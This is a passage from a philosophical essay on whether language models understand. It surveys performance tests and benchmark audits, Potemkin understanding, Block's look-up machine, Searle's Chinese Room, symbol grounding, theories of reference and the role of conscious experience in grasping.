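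The saving also depends on an assumption, which they acknowledge, that the agent uses the procedure every time. An examiner who only looks at answers could check this only by asking the multiplication questions after all. So the short test relies on a belief about how the agent works, which Peirce's maxim was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How language models do on the two conditions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models could pass their test of understanding in very narrow domains, such as capital cities, but couldn't be said to understand anything nontrivial. That conclusion still looked right in 2025, when *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reported that almost every leading model made mistakes on almost every easy benchmark, even after researchers had removed the faulty questions.

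By late 2026 the best models clear the passing grade in much harder domains. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed the apparent errors of leading models on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases they audited came from faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged between 79% and 95% on every benchmark. The physicists dropped many flawed questions, so the scores before and after don't cover quite the same material, but the corrected scores are well above the passing grade of 0.7.

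The audit also creates a problem for the other condition. To show that ridiculous answers are rarer than one in 1,900, the examiner needs an answer key whose errors are at least that rare, and none of these benchmarks had one that came close.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test for ridiculous answers. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four close variants, with tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a family as solved only if a model answered all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Most of the remaining errors were visual. The researchers had chosen prompts that at least one model got wrong, so these figures overstate how often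 models fail at easy tasks in general.

If every error counts as ridiculous, an error rate of 2% to 4% is still some 40 to 80 times the ceiling. But human raters with pen and paper got only 90.8% of the original prompts right, and reviewers attributed every miss to the rater rather than the question. By that standard, the raters understand less than the models do. It seems more sensible to treat a miscounted mug as a slip and give it a low score above zero. The verdict then depends on where the examiner separates slips from nonsense, which the definition leaves to the scoring function. The test is also too small to show that anyone meets the ceiling, since even a perfect score on 544 questions would leave an upper limit of 0.0055 on the rate of ridiculous answers, about ten times the ceiling.

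The way a question is asked can matter as much as its subject. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models designs for beams and disks, half of which exceeded a mechanical limit. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini rejected every flawed design that they had accepted while writing a full answer. An examiner who asked only about feasibility would therefore conclude that the models understand the limits, while one who mostly asked for full calculations would be less confident of this.

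Models could also avoid some bad answers by answering "I don't know", but only if they detect that they are going wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) set problems under altered laws, such as force equal to mass times velocity. The models missed their own mistake in 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error. The sample is very small, but the models missed at least two-thirds of their errors under each of the three altered laws.

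### Why a short exam works for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why schools can test understanding with a few questions instead of thousands. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, and examiners choose questions that catch them. For example, a student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake.

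To state this formally, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or not, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* K is a minimal subset of X such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K, then f = f*.

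A person who gets everything in K right must have the concept. But a language model might have an interpretation outside F_h, and such an interpretation can agree with f* on all of K and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages.

This also explains why an ordinary exam can be so much shorter than Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test. Their limits hold for any pattern of errors, as long as the examiner draws the questions independently from the domain. A bar exam can be short because examiners know the mistakes law students tend to make.

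To look for Potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when producing an example under constraints, 40% when editing one, and about 28% when classifying examples, where guessing would fail 50% of the time. (The published figure for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

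A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions too, and that the study measured no human baseline. The first objection is serious. The child who memorised the electrician's sentence could define an electrical fire without being able to use the definition, so a definition is not a keystone even for people, and the experiment may not have found Potemkins in the formal sense. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this. They simulated a stricter exam that also required several correct classifications, and models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. The critic still thinks that people would do better than the models did, but without a baseline we don't know by how much.

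All seven models are now old, and the closest follow-up on newer ones uses a different kind of concept. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used puzzles in which the solver has to infer, from a few pairs of coloured grids, the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the standard puzzles. *PotARCin* then tested whether they could use the same rule in five other tasks: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a broken pair, and work backwards from the second grid to the first. The models succeeded at all five tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and for 1% to 8% of a fresh set of 50.

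Some of that drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks, since an agent with an independent 90% chance at each would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and there was again no proper human baseline. The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. Sometimes a model wrote a program that passed the puzzle's examples and then got a related task wrong. On the standard puzzles, about four in five of these wrong answers contradicted the model's own program. So a model that states a correct procedure doesn't reliably follow it, which undermines the shortcut of judging understanding by explanations.

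However, a patchy grasp of a rule does not necessarily mean no grasp. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models ten test grids for each of 1,600 similar puzzles. The most accurate model got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. The best models therefore probably had the rule, or something very close to it, for a fair number of puzzles but not for others.

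### Block's look-up machine

A defender of the performance account can take all these failures as reasons to ask more questions. Ned Block's argument concerns a machine that would pass however many were asked. Chen and colleagues think that it fits the current debate about "mere retrieval" better than Searle's Chinese Room does. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A typed conversation of at most an hour can go in only finitely many ways, because the alphabet is finite and people type at a limited speed.
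2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every such conversation in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. A machine that finds the conversation so far on the list, and prints the next line, would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.
4. This machine works nothing out. Any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.
5. A machine of that kind doesn't understand what it is talking about.

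It follows that sensible replies, even to every possible question, are not enough for understanding. How the machine produces them matters too.

The usual reply is that such a machine could not exist. If the judge chooses from just 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, there are 10⁶⁰ possible conversations to store, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that passes a long and varied test in the real world must therefore produce its answers in a way that needs less storage.

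Block can accept this, because an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition. The reply also relies on good performance as evidence that something economical is going on inside, which is Dr Decode's position and not a performance account. And some look-up tables are feasible. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers below a million has a trillion entries and would fit on a few hard drives. If the domain is addition in that range, the table satisfies Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition with a perfect score.

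Defenders could agree that the table understands that domain. But they hold that natural domains are never small, so they could instead ask the table for 1,000,001 + 1 or for the reason we carry digits. This reply works well against the table of sums but less well against Block's machine, whose programmers could extend the list from an hour of conversation to a human lifetime. A defender would then have to reject the fifth premise and accept that the machine understands. Peirce's maxim supports this conclusion, though many people find it absurd.

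### Mathematics as a test case

Leyton-Brown and Shoham credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the observation that someone who settled whether P = NP would need no further evidence of understanding the theory of computing. They suggest that when all the questions are open problems, the examiner could apply the passing grade to an agent's best answer and ignore the average. Claude would then pass in number theory for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis it produced with Levent Alpöge.

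We would say this of a person because nobody gets that far without understanding the field. The proof is in effect a keystone set with one member, so the inference is safe only if machines can't reach such proofs in a way that people can't. A system can, for instance, generate a great many attempts and keep those that the proof checker Lean accepts. Lean also prevents ridiculous answers, because the system never submits an invalid proof, however much nonsense the model writes along the way. But there are far more possible proofs of that length than entries even in Block's list, so blind search could not have found this one. Something systematic must have guided the search, but the proof alone doesn't show whether it resembles a number theorist's understanding.

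In September 2026, two months before that proof, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They object to what the companies' race to solve famous problems does to mathematics, and the understanding they care about is presumably that of mathematicians, so it doesn't follow that the AI systems have none. But if proving a theorem were all there is to understanding it, a proof wouldn't be just a proxy for understanding.

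A performance account can agree, and treat the proof as one answer among many. Avigad's theorem about sums of two squares suggests what other questions we might ask. One is whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b², such as 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², always has the same form. Someone who understands the proof by norms can replace the square root of −1 with the square root of −2 and see that it does (for example, 33 = 5² + 2 × 2²), whereas someone who has only checked the algebra for a² + b² has to start again. So at least part of the difference between the two proofs shows up in performance on similar questions. For the Riemann hypothesis, an examiner could ask which assumptions the argument needs, which step fails if one of them is weaker, and whether the argument extends to related functions.

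It is less clear how to score an answer to "What is the main idea?" without already knowing what understanding is. An examiner could measure the answer's effect on others. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention research that values an explanation by how much it improves a student model's performance, and the examiner could similarly count what mathematicians can prove after reading Claude's account of the proof. That would measure something close to what the medallists want. But a good textbook also helps its readers prove things, and nobody thinks the textbook understands number theory. A defender of the performance definition can reply that a textbook can't answer follow-up questions, but Block's machine can, so the defender still has to say which of Block's premises is false.

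## Whether understanding needs a connection to the world

Block's machine could talk about fires for a lifetime without any contact with one. Some people think this is a bigger flaw than its crude method. In their view, nobody understands the word "fire", let alone fires, unless something connects the word to real fires. Philosophers and AI researchers call this connection *grounding*. If understanding requires grounding, a system could produce perfect answers by a clever, efficient method and still understand nothing.

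### The Chinese Room

The dispute about grounding grew out of Searle's Chinese Room. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, though this wasn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

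Searle imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more sheets, and the rules tell him which shapes to send back in response to which shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call these sheets stories and questions and call his replies answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but there he knows what the words mean.

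The rule book doesn't have to be a list of answers like the one in Block's machine. It can be any program at all, so a defender of AI can't answer Searle just by pointing to a more sophisticated program. Set out so that each of three main replies denies a different premise, the argument is:

1. A man who knows no Chinese could follow a program that gives a fluent speaker's answers, and he would still not understand Chinese.
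2. If the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does any larger system that he is part of.
3. The same goes for every other program, including one that copies the workings of a Chinese speaker's brain.
4. Connecting the program to cameras and motors would give the man more symbols to handle, but no understanding of Chinese.
5. Therefore, no machine understands Chinese just because it runs a program, whatever the program is and whatever the machine is connected to.

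Defenders of the *systems reply* deny premise 2. They compare the man to a computer's processor and say that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Block was one of the first to defend this reply. This is consistent with his argument about his own machine, because that machine only retrieves answers, while a program in the room might work them out.

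Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he could converse in Chinese outdoors, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. His critics reply that something in the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. If someone asks him in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer won't be about his own breakfast or come from his own memories. Jack Copeland compares the man to someone catching a cricket ball, when parts of the catcher's brain solve equations that the catcher couldn't.

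Searle thinks these critics assume what they need to prove. He asks why they don't also credit his stomach with understanding, since at some level of description it processes information too. He is right that they haven't shown that anything in the room understands Chinese. But his argument depends on premise 2, and the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't establish it, just as the fact that no single neuron understands English doesn't show that people don't.

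Those who give the *brain-simulator reply* deny premise 3. They imagine a program that reproduces, firing by firing, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes that have a connection for each synapse, and has the man open and shut the valves. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to cause understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he is now relying on the intuition that water pipes don't understand things, rather than on what he would notice from inside the room.

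Paul and Patricia Churchland give a reason to distrust that intuition. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but would be wrong to conclude that light isn't an electromagnetic wave, because visible light is the same kind of wave at a vastly higher frequency. The man in the Chinese room is similarly slow. A language model of GPT-3's size has more than 100 billion weights and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce one token. At one operation a second, he would take over 6,000 years per token. Our intuitions about such a slow process aren't worth much, but that isn't evidence that the process amounts to understanding.

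Other critics imagine surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbours in exactly the same way. She would go on talking as before. If the chips lack whatever power Searle has in mind, she would at some point stop meaning anything by her words, and nobody listening could tell when. Searle allows that materials other than brain tissue might have the power and calls this an empirical question. But he doesn't specify the power well enough for anyone to test for it. (He later tied understanding to consciousness, which is a further requirement.)

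The *robot reply*, directed at premise 4, is that a computer in a robot with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is in roughly the way a child does. Searle first notes that its proponents concede that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more symbols he can't read. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up his answer as "just more Chinese".

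The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man sitting between the camera and the motors is the wrong kind of causal link, and that this doesn't show every kind would fail. Searle's answer also depends on premise 2, since the robot, not the man inside it, was supposed to understand. The brain's visual areas are in much the same position as the man, because they receive only nerve signals. If that doesn't stop people from understanding what they see, it is not clear why it should stop a robot.

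### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply but was more hopeful about machines than Searle was. In 1990 he asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He called this the *symbol grounding problem* and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A learner who looks up a word finds only more words to look up, and eventually returns to words she has already looked up.

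Suppose a dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot" and "lukewarm" as "between hot and cold". Even if she already knows the other words in these definitions, she can't learn any of the three from the dictionary alone. But once she has touched something hot and heard it called "hot", she can work out "cold" and then "lukewarm".

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, and *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examine how large a starting vocabulary a learner would need to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. Both represent the dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. A starting vocabulary is enough if and only if it includes at least one word from every closed loop of arrows. If it misses a loop, she can't learn any word in that loop, because she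 would first have to know the word before it. Otherwise, she can always find an unknown word whose definition uses only words she knows, until she knows them all.

The starting words have to come from somewhere other than definitions, and Harnad thinks they come from being able to pick out things in the world by seeing and handling them. A language model trained only on text has many definitions to draw on but, on this view, no starting words.

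In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks and the castaway asks for help, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

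The argument behind the story starts from their definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Text contains only the expressions, which they call *form*. They hold that no system can learn a relation from only one side of it, so a system that learns from form alone can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

Bender and Koller's prediction has not held up for language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that models already gave plausible answers to the kind of practical question the octopus was supposed to fail. The models had read countless descriptions of bears, while the octopus had overheard only two people, but Bender and Koller's premise was about any amount of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a version in which the castaways never notice the switch, and many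 readers still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it. The argument then depends on the premise that form alone can't yield meaning, and the bear example adds no support.

### Meaning from relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject that premise. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), they hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice, quarks or prime numbers directly, and people understand these words mainly through their connections to other words. Text is full of such connections, so a model can learn them. On this account, circular dictionary definitions are not a defect, provided that there are enough of them and they interlock.

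An early experiment with GPT-3 gives this some support. Researchers drew a grid out of text characters, showed the model a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north", and tested it on others. It handled the new words even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So it was relying on how directions relate to each other, which it had learned from text.

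The mathematician Max Newman identified the main difficulty in 1928, in a different debate. Let A be a set of internal states with some relation R between them, and let B be any collection of the same number of things. Pair the states with the things in any way you like, calling the partner of state a f(a). Now define a relation R* on B by the rule

f(a) R* f(b) if and only if a R b.

The pairing preserves the structure exactly, whatever B contains. Ten states that mirror the similarities among ten colours therefore also mirror some relation among ten biscuits, and there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the states with the biscuits. If meaning were only a matter of matching structure, the states would be as much about the biscuits as about the colours.

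Piantadosi and Hill's defenders can insist on relations that matter independently of the pairing, such as distance or similarity. This helps a great deal, because if a thousand states have the same pattern as the distances between a thousand cities, hardly any other thousand places on Earth will fit. But something other than the pattern must still make it a pattern of distances rather than, say, train fares.

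An agent may be able to understand some words through their relations to other words alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of "and" is probably its role in reasoning. Mathematical words look similar, since we can't perceive prime numbers with our senses. The lack of a body therefore seems a poor reason to deny that Claude understands the Riemann hypothesis, even if it is a good reason to doubt that a model understands "lukewarm".

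### Reference through other people

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment more directly challenges the idea that internal relations fix meaning. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. A man on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew that water is H₂O, has a double on Twin Earth, and everything relevant in their heads is the same. But when they say "water", the man on Earth is talking about H₂O and his double is talking about XYZ. The men differ in which liquid they and their neighbours have been drinking, washing in and naming.

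Many philosophers conclude that a word refers to something partly because of the word's causal history, which can run through other people. We can refer to Napoleon without having met him because we got his name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Napoleon himself. We can refer to someone even when we are mistaken about them. A person whose only belief about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic is still talking about Peano, even though Richard Dedekind published those axioms first.

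Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. The people who wrote the training text used "Peano" to refer to Peano, and the model's use of the name descends from theirs. If ants accidentally spelled "Peano" in the sand, their trail would refer to nobody, because it would have no such link to earlier uses of the name. On this view, the octopus might refer to coconuts when it uses the word, because the castaways did.

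Critics reply that passing words on is not the same as joining the people who use them. A printing press also reproduces the name "Peano" from someone who used it to mean Peano, but the press doesn't refer to anyone. According to Chen and colleagues, critics say a model lacks sensory contact with the world and intentions to communicate. Mandelkern and Linzen's supporters can point out that a model, unlike a press, uses the name in new sentences and answers questions about Peano. But this reply relies on what the model can do now, so they would have to add a condition about abilities to an account that began with the model's history.

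### Functions that come from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to say what else the history has to include. They call the language-model version of Harnad's puzzle the *vector grounding problem*, because language models compute with vectors. They argue that Harnad's own solution doesn't work as it stands, because linking a word to a sensory image connects one internal state to another without settling what the image is about. Linking a word to other words or to a database has the same problem. In their view, a word needs *referential grounding*, a connection to the thing itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them on this point but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

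Drawing on theories of how mental states come to be about things, they set two conditions:

- The state must carry information about the thing because of some causal connection, and the system must use that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire for anyone who makes no use of it.
- The state must have acquired the function of carrying that information, through learning or selection. This makes mistakes possible. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they fire and there is no edge.

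They think that language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the world affects what people write and that writing affects the model. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are connected to uranium only in this indirect way.

The second condition is harder to meet. Learning to predict the next token gives a model a function that concerns only text, and a model that correctly predicts a common falsehood has fulfilled that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore point to later training on human ratings, in which truthfulness is one of the standards. They argue that this training gives a model the function of saying what is true, so the model misrepresents the world when it says something false.

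But suppose all the raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and reward the model for agreeing. The training history is consistent with the model having the function of telling the truth, and failing, or of satisfying raters, and succeeding. Automatic checks partly avoid this problem, since whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what the raters believe. These checks work well for code and mathematics, but provide little information about things like hamburgers.

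Schüle (2024) raises a different doubt in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. He thinks this later training mostly controls a model's output and does little to its internal representations, and he notes that earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways without it. If so, it seems odd that the later training would make the representations about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that Putnam's two men are also alike inside and still mean different things. That is a fair reply, but it implies that a model might behave the same way whether or not its words have meaning.

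### What cameras and robots change

Many leading models now take in images, audio or video as well as text. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into commands for a robot's motors. Bender and Koller's premise about form doesn't directly apply to these systems, because they learn from more than form.

Pictures supply information that text tends to leave out. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to realise that she could see the popcorn. A later study traced many errors of this kind to gaps in what models knew about the world, and found that spelling out the missing facts fixed many of them. This suggests that the models lacked information, not some special contact with the world that only sight provides. Training on images also doesn't guarantee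 that a model understands what they show. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models trained on images have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under".

Coelho Mollo and Millière use an imaginary implant, the *sensorigraph*, to distinguish sensory data from contact with the world. It records everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. Developers then train a model to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The model would link the word "coffee" to the smell, the taste and the movement of lifting a cup. But it would learn from other people's experiences of coffee, as a language model does, so if a language model's training leaves it cut off from the world, this model's training does too.

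When a robot learns from its own attempts, the feedback doesn't depend on what any rater believes. If it reaches left for a cup that isn't there, its hand closes on air. Training on many such results would give its internal states the function of tracking cups, about as clearly as Coelho Mollo and Millière could require. Software agents get similar feedback when they delete a file and then can't open it. However, van Duijn and colleagues point out that most of this feedback reaches an agent only as text in its current input, and changes its weights only if developers train it further on a record of what happened. They know of no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words involved.

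The effect on the dispute depends on the account.

| Account | If the model also learns from images | If it also acts and learns from the results |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No change, since the man in the room gets more symbols | No change, for the same reason |
| Harnad | A start, if the model can pick out the things that words name | Much closer to what he asks for |
| Bender and Koller | It no longer learns from form alone, but may still have no grip on what speakers intend | Words now go with actions, though intentions remain in dispute |
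| Piantadosi and Hill | More relations to learn from | More again |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Not needed for reference | Not needed for reference |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Not enough by itself | The world can correct it without going through raters |

Searle already considered a robot in 1980, so building one gives his supporters no new reason to change their minds. They would need a reason to reject premise 2.

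### Referring to a thing and understanding it

A complete answer about the meaning of words would still leave much of the question about understanding open. Schüle treats word and sentence meaning as a narrower topic than understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière state that they are not claiming that language models understand anything. The child whose house burned down can refer to faulty wiring because she got the phrase from adults who knew what it meant, though she has no idea how wiring starts a fire. If the insurer's agent means electrical resistance by "resistance", we still have to ask it about the extension lead to test its understanding.

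Chen and colleagues describe another case, in which an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Conversations with another woman, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met her. Its beliefs, if it has any, are about Alex, so we might say that it understands Alex and not Alex B. But it would be just as well prepared to help Alex B., so anyone who cares mainly about what the therapist can do will see no difference in understanding.

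It is less clear whether someone could understand a subject without the sensory contact that Harnad's learner needs. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox as a baby, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. He had never knowingly seen a colour, but he could explain how a lens bends light and how a rainbow forms. However, he could feel the sun's warmth and talk with people who could see, so his case doesn't show that a system with no connection to light could do the same.

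## Whether understanding needs conscious experience

Saunderson could explain how a rainbow forms, but he never learned what one looks like. Did he understand rainbows less well than a sighted physicist, or just as well but without an experience that the physicist happens to have? The experience in question is what philosophers call *phenomenal consciousness*: what it is like for someone to see red, feel pain or follow an argument. People make three different claims about how it relates to understanding:

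- Understanding often feels like something.
- The experience is part of what understanding is.
- Only a conscious being can understand anything.

Few people deny that understanding often feels like something, but a machine might still understand without the feeling. Even if experience is part of understanding red, it may not be part of understanding contract law. Experience could also be necessary for understanding love without being part of that understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that feeling love may be the only way to build an internal model of it, but that the understanding consists in having the model.

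### Seeing the Sun to scale

Tara, who is twelve, reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it and knows enough maths to work out what follows from it. Then she sees a scale drawing of the two and takes in for the first time how big the Sun is. Bourget argues in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* that her grasp of the fact has improved, although she believes the same thing and can draw the same conclusions as before.

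Bourget finds the same change in other cases. Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white room, knows that ripe tomatoes are red and then sees one. Annie knows how slaughterhouses treat cattle but buys meat anyway, until she visits one and feels miserable on the animals' behalf. In his view, each woman now experiences something she already believed.

The simplest version of the theory comes from Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*. To grasp a proposition P is to have an experience with P as its content. But Tara doesn't experience the Sun and the Earth themselves, or a ratio as exact as 1.3 million. In 2015 Bourget replied that she fully grasps a different, vaguer proposition. His later version allows degrees instead:

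a person grasps P more fully the more of its constituents she experiences, or is disposed to experience, and the more closely those experiences match them.

X is a constituent of P if nobody could experience P without experiencing X. For example, nobody can experience a square next to a circle without experiencing squareness. The experiences also have to make up the thought. If Tara thinks about the Sun while looking at a beach ball and a pea, seeing them doesn't improve her grasp unless she uses those experiences to think about the Sun. Dispositions to have the experiences count too, because Mary still grasps what red is when she is asleep.

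Pictures can mislead about numbers, though. Bourget's 2015 paper compares the Sun and the Earth to a basketball and an apple seed. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so next to a basketball 24 cm across, the Earth should be 2.2 mm across. An apple seed has several times the volume of a ball that size. Bourget can accept this, since he thinks we experience such ratios only roughly. But Tara needs the number to notice that the seed is too big, so understanding the Sun's size must take more than the picture.

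### The argument against abilities

Bourget argues mainly against the view that grasping is an ability to draw inferences. He can infer from the Sun's volume, 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, that it would make a bad tennis ball, yet he thinks nothing running through his mind would be different if the true figure were ten times larger. He also quotes Knut Nordby, who was completely colour-blind and knew the science of colour thoroughly, but wrote that none of it helped him "to understand the true nature of colours". Conversely, someone looking at a rectangle grasps its shape perfectly even if she can't work out that two triangles would make one.

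He adds that any proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a finite brain can draw only finitely many. If grasp were the proportion of consequences a person can draw, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. This objection is weaker than the others because Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition weights each question by its probability instead of counting all questions equally, so a person can score well by answering the likely ones.

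Nordby's case is harder to answer. The philosopher David Lewis held that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising red and imagining it. A camera can recognise red, so that ability needs no experience. But imagining red is itself an experience. A defender of Lewis's view must therefore either exclude imagining and say that Nordby lacked only the ability to recognise colours, or include it and accept that some understanding needs experience.

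### Whether thinking has an experience of its own

Bourget can extend his theory from colours and sizes, which we can see, to arguments and explanations only if thinking has experiences of its own. Galen Strawson imagines two men listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem to differ because one of them understands. Sceptics reply that the French speaker also hears where each word ends, and has different images and emotions. David Pitt argues that we know which thought we are having without inferring it, and that we could do so only if each thought had its own felt character. A sceptic can answer that a thought might simply cause us to report it correctly.

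Bourget himself makes the more modest claim that our experiences extend about as far as the things our prehistoric ancestors often had to think about, such as people, danger and causes, but not to viruses, galaxies, contracts or language models. We can partly grasp abstract subjects using pictures, and by experiencing the logical structure of sentences as we talk ourselves through a problem.

Bourget's theory implies that nobody fully grasps contract law. It also has trouble explaining why one lawyer understands contract law so much better than another. Bourget answers a similar question, about how experts on knowledge differ from non-experts, by saying that experts are disposed to call up more of the relevant experiences. He accepts that these dispositions are like inferences, so for abstract subjects his theory comes close to the inference-based theory he rejects.

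Bourget's view also implies that a beaver could grasp a complex proposition just by experiencing it, even if the beaver could do nothing with the proposition. Bourget accepts this and gives little weight to intuitions about such far-fetched cases. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees that grasping is a matter of experience, but describes it as matching what we experience with what we are thinking about. On that account, the beaver would at least need a thought to match with its experience.

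In the early 1990s Searle argued that an unconscious state has real content only if it is of a kind that could become conscious. A man can want water without wanting H₂O if he doesn't know that they are the same. Searle held that no facts about the man's behaviour or neurons settle which he wants, whereas his conscious thoughts do. On this view, if a language model could never be conscious, none of its states would be about anything. Critics can reply that the two desires do differ in their effects, because a thirsty man who knows no chemistry might refuse a bottle labelled "H₂O". Searle would count the refusal only as evidence of what the man wants, so the remaining disagreement is over whether anything besides consciousness could determine a thought's content.

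### When the feeling of understanding is wrong

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people's sense of understanding matches what they can explain. According to Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the procedure was as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
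2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms about half a standard deviation (0.49) lower after trying to explain them, a result known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found the illusion in children and experts, and in people's understanding of the effects of government policies. Graduates overestimated their understanding of their own subject, but not of everyday devices.

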